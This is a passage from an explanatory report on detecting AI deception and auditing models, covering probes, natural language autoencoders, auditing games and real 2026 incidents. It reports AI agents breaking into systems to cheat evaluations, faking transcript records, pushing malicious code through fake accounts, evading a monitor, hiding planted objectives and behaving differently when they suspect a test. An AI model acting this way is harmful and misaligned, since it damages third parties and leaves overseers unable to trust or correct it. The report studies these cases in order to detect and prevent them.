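Finally, the researchers score a large collection of harmless responses and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. The false alarm rate is then 1%, at least on similar text. The detection rate is the share of deceptive responses that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both rates.

### A rare event and a 1% error rate

Suppose a company uses a probe to check 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe flags 95% of the deceptive transcripts and 1% of the honest ones. That is 95 deceptive transcripts and 9,999 honest ones, so only about 0.94% of the 10,094 flagged transcripts are deceptive.

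In general, if a fraction π of transcripts is deceptive, t is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When deception is rare, the false positive rate, f, affects the share of flags that are correct far more than the detection rate, t, does. Catching all 100 deceptive transcripts instead of 95 would barely change that share. For half of the flags to be correct, the probe could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 honest transcripts.

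Such a flag isn't strong enough evidence for a company to punish a user, retrain a model or stop a release. But the probe still narrows the search, because one in 106 flagged transcripts is deceptive, compared with one in 10,000 before. A slower and more expensive method can now check 10,094 transcripts instead of a million. Suppose a language model reads them and flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 1% of the honest ones. It passes on about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms, few enough for people to read. This assumes that the language model and the probe make different mistakes. If the same harmless phrases trigger both, many more false alarms will get through.

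*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described systems that use probes first and then a language model. Those systems look for misuse by people, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking, not for deception by the model. In October 2026, OpenAI reported using the same arrangement to watch for misbehaviour by its own models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says that OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. A language model then reviews what the probes flag. Advanced training runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, bypass the probes and go straight to that review.

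OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the transcripts that the probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour (Diario TI, 2026). In the example above, the probe misses five deceptive transcripts, and a 5% sample would include 0.25 of them on average. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find individual misses, but it can show that the probe misses a whole category. If the probe missed 2,000 transcripts of the same kind, the sample would include about 100 of them.

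### Probes for reward hacking

A false alarm rate of 1% matters much less when the behaviour is common. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, says this is true of reward hacking, which means satisfying whatever measure decides a model's reward without doing the intended task, for instance by copying an answer key. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for AI agents. At 50%, the probe from the last example would flag 480 of 1,000 attempts, and 475 of those flags would be correct.

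Those rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's description of reward hacking in practice includes copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem afresh, which most people would call cheating. It also includes recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which an honest programmer might do too.

Goodfire's researchers found the direction for reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding in the map the information it would need to recreate the photograph.

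These passages are good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a test, because they are prose and the researchers had derived the direction from code. They also suggest a source of false alarms, since the direction might activate on text that only describes cheating, such as an encyclopedia entry, or when an agent honestly reports a flaw in its own grader.

Goodfire says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the chain of thought. It also says that using a language model to judge every output would be slow and prohibitively expensive. With a cheap probe, engineers could pause a training run while a model is cheating, or find and repair the impossible tasks that encourage it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, but all three models are open, so other researchers can check the results.

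Reward hacking involves deception when a model hides what it did, but a model can also reward hack openly, for example by copying an answer key. According to Goodfire, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for a way to cheat on an evaluation, and some of them tried to alter their own transcripts.

### Why researchers use plain probes

Goodfire found its direction without a sparse autoencoder, and an experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that using one might have made the probe worse. The experiment helped turn the DeepMind team away from sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had expected probes limited to a few readable features to do better on unfamiliar text, because an ordinary probe can use every activation in a layer and easily picks up accidental patterns in its training data.

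The researchers tested this on requests with harmful intent, using 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from different sources. Many of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to make the model ignore its safety training. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. Two jailbreaks and two of these disguises appeared only in the test set, so that a probe couldn't succeed by memorising them.

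Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar test set. A probe that used a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did well on examples like those it had trained on but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, and these did significantly worse on the new examples than probes trained on the real activations. The autoencoder had apparently lost information that the task needed. Another possible explanation for its poor results is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the ordinary probe succeeded by combining many concepts, which its detection rate alone would not reveal.

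The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. Its features showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before comparing the methods. That slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting as a shortcut. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that probes built on sparse autoencoders didn't consistently beat simpler ones, even in difficult conditions where they might have had an advantage.

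Neel Nanda, who worked on both projects, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. Harmful requests are easier to recognise than deception, though, because people can read a request and agree on whether it is harmful.

### Does anyone have real examples of deception?

The 95% detection rate in the base-rate example was hypothetical. To measure a real one, researchers need responses that they know are deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack such responses.

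One difficulty is telling strategic deception from habit. A stick insect deceives predators without doing anything. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without knowing what its owner believes. A bluffing poker player thinks about what an opponent will conclude, and would play differently against a different opponent. Language models can behave like any of these, so a detector that recognises one kind of deception may miss another.

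In one experiment that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. Researchers can't tell from the summaries whether the model planned this to get past the monitor or acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities.

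Another difficulty is role-play. One of the best-known attempts to detect deception with probes, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, used a test in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. The bot receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie or confess. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that the model may treat the whole scenario as an instruction to play a dishonest character. In that case, it would lie to the manager as part of the role, without trying to deceive the user.

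The researchers found some support for this in MASK, a set of prompts for measuring how often models lie. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture before assuring the president that all was well. When the researchers asked it what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

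A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. By contrast, when a MASK prompt gave it a character to play, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda say that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps people predict its behaviour. By that standard, Gemini may have believed that it was Qwen. In that case, labelling its answer a lie would teach the probe to recognise an honest mistake.

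Even correct labels wouldn't guarantee a working probe, because deception might have no common signature in the activations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can see the pattern, but the program doesn't have to represent discovered attacks internally, since it may find each move by a separate search.

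### Ways around the missing examples

Researchers could try to detect a broader category, statements that the model itself treats as false. Examples of these are easier to produce than examples of strategic deception, and a detector for them would also catch strategic lies. But it would flag plenty of innocent fiction, and researchers would still have to establish what the model believes.

Researchers could also train a model to hold a known false belief, or to lie about a particular subject. They then have to check that the training worked. If they have also trained the model to hide the truth, they can't check by asking it. If they haven't, the model often answers yes when asked whether it just lied, so this question is a baseline that will be hard for a probe to beat.

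The most promising approach is to study agents, because their actions can contradict their words. In a post about how it measures alignment, OpenAI says its audits found models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Such a case might still be a habit that training happened to reward, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think this is true of many natural cases. They still consider a specific behaviour in current models a useful target for a detector, and one that is harder to fake. Goodfire's work on reward hacking fits that advice.

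Probes trained on simple lies may also detect strategic ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda don't rule this out, since researchers can already steer models reasonably well with a direction derived from a single pair of prompts. But they object that nobody can currently test it, and a company would want evidence before it delayed a release because of a probe.

The complaint applies less to a probe used only as a first filter. Someone reviews each transcript the probe flags, so the company soon learns how many flags are false. To learn how many deceptive transcripts the probe missed, it still needs the examples that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda say are lacking.

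### Can interpretability make detection reliable?

Supporters of interpretability have often argued that a sufficiently capable model could fake good behaviour perfectly, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder. If so, researchers would have to examine those processes to be sure that a model is honest. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he used to believe this but no longer does.

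Nanda accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws but thinks interpretability has equally deep ones. Its best tools leave errors, and networks store many features in overlapping sets of neurons. It is also very hard to prove that a model isn't deceptive, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect any current method to reach that for an AI far smarter than people. He isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because AI systems may soon do the research themselves.

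One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A third thought Nanda was asking for too much, and that it would be enough to know whether deception was common and rising or rare and falling. A probe with a steady error rate could help determine this even if most of its flags were wrong, provided deception was common enough to stand out from the false alarms.

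Nanda himself wants a combination of imperfect defences. In 2025 he would probably not have put interpretability first, because reading chains of thought seemed an easier win. He argued that a model working at the limit of its ability probably needs to write down its intermediate steps. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra's evasion may be largely confined to tasks with little reasoning. One commenter doubted that the method would last, expecting future models to reason in a form that people can't read. Astra still reasons in ordinary language, but its chain of thought gives monitors less information, which strengthens the case for including probes among the defences.

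A probe adds more to other defences when it fails in different cases. If a probe and a chain-of-thought monitor each miss 20% of deceptive transcripts, and their misses are independent, only 4% will get past both. If they miss the same transcripts, that figure stays at 20% and the probe adds nothing. The way researchers label their examples could make the misses overlap more. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn that if researchers count a response as deceptive only when the chain of thought contains a plan to deceive, the resulting probe may detect those written plans, which the monitor could already read.

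## Auditing a model and explaining what it did

In an audit, an investigator gets a model and has to work out whether anything is wrong with it, what the fault is and where it came from. Training a deception probe is different because researchers must first decide to look for deception. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives flattery and hidden goals as examples of what an audit looks for, but nobody can list every possible fault, so nobody can collect labelled examples of them all.

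It is also hard to tell whether an audit that found nothing has missed a fault. Researchers at Anthropic therefore proposed auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

### A game with a known answer

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an auditing game that several later studies reuse. The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, a second network that scores a language model's answers during training. The training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models make mistakes, which a language model can exploit to get high scores for bad answers.

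*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues trained a hidden aim into a model. They first trained it on text that included invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The fake paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models allegedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when talking to users, and to hide that it was doing so.

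An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To win, the auditor must discover that the model has learned about these supposed errors and is exploiting them. Someone could write a separate test for each symptom without learning what connects them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden aim. But a person can play only once, and four teams are too few to show which tools matter, so Anthropic had AI agents play. An agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

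### Did the tools find the aim or the training data?

The agents could chat with the model, inspect features from a sparse autoencoder, and search the training data by meaning. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search were key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

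These two contributions are hard to separate. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. The autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way of searching the training data, with features leading the agents to the incriminating passages.

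That is still useful to an auditor who has the training data. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a real fault might come from extremely rare passages, or from no specific passages at all. An auditor would then have to get the information from the model itself.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic published a tool for this in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder compresses activations and rebuilds them, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed form is a short piece of text instead of a list of feature strengths. It works as follows:

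1. Researchers run the model they want to study on some text and record its activations at one layer for one token. Call these **h**.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with **h** inserted in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a guess, **ĥ**, at the original activations.
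4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖². The original model stays fixed.

The reconstructor outputs numbers, so researchers can train it in the ordinary way. The verbalizer outputs words, which can't change by a small amount, so researchers train it with reinforcement learning instead. For the openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

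The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

Here **h̄** is the average activation over many texts. A reconstructor that always output this average, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a good deal.

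This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and without initial training the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This initial training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. It also taught the verbalizer to write things that sound like a model's thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it introduces unknown biases.

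Researchers checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their parts or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information seems to come from the words' meaning.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot. The first line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed the related words to match. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

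Steering of this kind might just make the word "mouse" more likely, so another of their tests is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the model's instructions rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit hadn't mentioned them. The behaviour was fragile, however, and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public version of the model.

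### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the method's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. The model seemed to persistently treat Russian as the user's true first language. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Researchers probably would not have thought to train a probe for this in advance.

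The method also revealed evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in the model's written output. In one safety test, the model is given information that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but one of the method's descriptions read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

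Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured unspoken awareness on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and produced a description for each. A transcript counted as showing awareness if a language model judged that at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions such as deleting important files. The rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations with users.

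The 5% threshold is weakly supported. The researchers chose it because 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%, also counted as aware (both were conversations about designing evaluations). With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 10%. Small errors by the judge also matter, because a transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. An evaluation with a rate of 6% may therefore be no different from ordinary use, but these errors would not easily explain a rate of 26%.

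Better evidence comes from changing how much a situation resembles a test. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that a rate of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure was even lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

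Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a probe, or a follow-up question to the model, might also detect evaluation awareness. They prefer their natural language autoencoder to a question because a model might answer dishonestly, or might recognize the test only when asked about it. A probe avoids both problems and takes much less compute, so it seems the better choice once researchers know what they are looking for. Discoveries like the Russian one are a stronger reason to use the autoencoder.

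### The game without the training data

To test that case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden aim, this time training both kinds of autoencoder only on general data, without the invented documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited the model. The agent won 12% to 15% of the time when it had natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data. It won less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

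In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the descriptions at different points in its response, some of which referred to "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that linked the model's odd behaviors.

A win rate of 15% can still be useful because an auditor can try many times. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one win about 80% of the time. The auditor would then have to recognise the right report among the ten, which is harder in a real audit than in a game where the answer is known.

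Earlier work also helped the researchers choose which layer to read. It had located a feature for reward model biases just before the middle of the model, so they read activations there. When autoencoders were trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, their output often described particular symptoms but not the aim behind them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read and would have to train autoencoders at several.

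Searching the right data was still a strong alternative. Agents that could search only the data from the first training stage found the fake Oxford paper almost immediately, and natural language autoencoders did not help them further. Agents that could search all the data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and looked mostly there. Natural language autoencoders did raise those agents' win rate.

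### Invented details and other costs

The descriptions contain many false statements. One wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text. Another, about a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that isn't in the passage. An auditor can catch these errors by checking the original text, but can't check a claim about what the model was planning that way.

To learn when the descriptions are reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied claims they could check. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for confirmation by other methods. This is sensible, but nobody has shown that claims about a model's thinking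 follow the same pattern as claims about its input. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, a study by outside researchers, uses the word "false" cautiously for a related reason. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, it probably doesn't describe the model's computation, but nobody can rule out that the computation involved something related to dogs.

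The method also takes a lot of computation. Training it for Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial preparation. Each activation then takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing a transcript of 10,000 tokens means generating 5 million. When a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens, auditors have to choose which parts to read.

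### Are planted faults too easy to find?

A tool that works on one planted aim may not work on others. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI agent then investigated each model and could name ten suspected behaviours, succeeding if any of them was right.

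An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It makes the model continue plain text outside the format of a conversation, while a second model supplies a wide variety of openings. This requires no access to activations. Tools that did use activations helped somewhat on the easiest models but made the agent slightly less successful on those with the stronger training against confession. (Natural language autoencoders were not among the tools.)

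Agents often had the right evidence but couldn't use it. One of the models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on those. The results might therefore improve with a better investigator than the small model Sheshadri and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5.

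Some researchers warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely. On the other hand, researchers usually train planted models to hide their behaviour, which makes it harder to find, and a natural fault might come with no such training. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI agent work together to audit five models. The pair caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

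### After an incident

In 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems during security tests, which gave investigators naturally occurring cases to study. The investigators had to explain what the models had done and why.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public software library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model wrote in its chain of thought that this was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then reasoned that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026.

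Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's own search had missed a fourth incident. The company found it in August while collecting files for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

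The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which broke into a stranger's machine after accidentally disabling its intended target. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model considered whether the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and 21% described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. The model never said that the owner was probably an unrelated third party.

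Such answers are weak evidence of what happened. They are new outputs, and the earlier addition example showed that a model can give a false account of its own calculation. Here they also leave out the brief doubt in the transcript. Activations are a different kind of evidence, because anyone with the weights and the saved transcript can run the model over the same text and recreate them almost exactly. An investigator could then look for signs that the model recognised a real target while writing that it was in a simulation.

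In tests before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. These test results give some reason to look into the PyPI case, but they don't settle what happened there.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also had an incident with Mythos 5, this time after testers had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it set up fake accounts and used them to push a developer outside the test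 to accept harmful code. AISI and Anthropic agree that no other model they tested was as aggressive, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of being tested. Measurements of unspoken evaluation awareness could help answer this question, which affects how far the newer models' test results can be relied on.

### What METR could and couldn't see

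METR had less to work with when it investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

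METR could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't recreate the model's activations or test what it would have done in a slightly different situation. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope.

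The investigators still learned a lot from the transcripts. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They discussed this aim at length, so the investigators didn't need activations to discover it.

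The investigation also showed how transcripts can mislead. In about 7% of them, agents had faked the record of a command, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but a good fake would have been harder to find. The transcripts were also too long for people to read, often millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR caught Sol making errors and describing malicious actions too charitably, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

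Natural language autoencoders wouldn't have solved the problem of scale. At 500 tokens per description, describing every token in a million-token transcript would produce 500 million tokens. Investigators with access to the model could have used the method on a few key moments, such as when an agent decided to join the attack.

### How much should outside auditors see?

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to have more access, so that they can run the models and reproduce the behaviour, examine complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and run automated searches of the training data. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests retraining models without parts of the training data to see how their behaviour changes.

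OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report and allowed the report only thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. A commenter on the report's LessWrong post, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, still found the terms extremely restrictive and called for the same access and editorial independence that the American agency investigating air crashes has.

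More access has drawbacks. Every additional person or computer with access to the weights gives someone another way to steal them, and reactivating a model that has just attacked another company is also risky. In six days, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. Demanding terms could also discourage companies from inviting investigators. METR admits that this worry affected some of its wording and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. A law requiring access would remove that pressure.

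The experiments only partly support the argument that auditors need activations. The best tools in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues didn't use activations, but they did require more control over how the model receives its text than an ordinary chat window allows. They also cite a game in which auditors who could study only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Activations therefore seem most valuable where a model may be hiding something, though auditors first need to be able to run the model in any case.

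A company could reduce the risk of theft by keeping the weights on its own computers and running probes or natural language autoencoders at the auditor's request. OpenAI has already supplied METR with additional data in a similar way. The auditor would still need a way to check that the company had run the right model and handed over all the results.

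## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

When an automated system refuses somebody a loan, a job or a benefit, that person usually gets a short letter. The law in Europe and the United States gives some of these people a right to know more, and a common argument for interpretability is that companies need it to comply.

### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and CK wanted to know how the assessment had produced an unfavourable result.

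Her claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. In most cases where the law allows the decision, they can also give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. The Court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as a decision, even if the agency leaves the final choice to others. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it counts if another company "draws strongly" on it when agreeing or ending a contract.

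Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information didn't match the facts, since the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. If so, the explanation was unfaithful, because it described a different calculation from the one that had counted against her.

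An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data are assigned the same value. The expert also wanted a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse leaving the explanation out. For a credit profile, the Court said, it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

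Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austria couldn't keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

The expert's list suggests that the score came from something like a table of points, which most people could follow. In that case, CK lacked an explanation because the company kept its method secret, and no advance in interpretability would have helped her.

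The kind of answer the Court suggested also doesn't require looking inside the model. A lender can keep lowering the debt on an application and rerunning the model until the refusal becomes an approval. Researchers call the result a counterfactual explanation. Its weakness is that a smaller debt, a higher income or a longer time in the same job might each reverse the same refusal, and the lender chooses which to mention.

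### The AI Act and its dates

If software ranks job applicants and a manager then makes a real choice among them, the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can still apply, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already gives them that right.

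The systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the list, which includes systems for admitting students, filtering job applications, evaluating workers and controlling access to essential services and benefits. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that judge people's creditworthiness are also high-risk.

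In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Omnibus didn't postpone it. It has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

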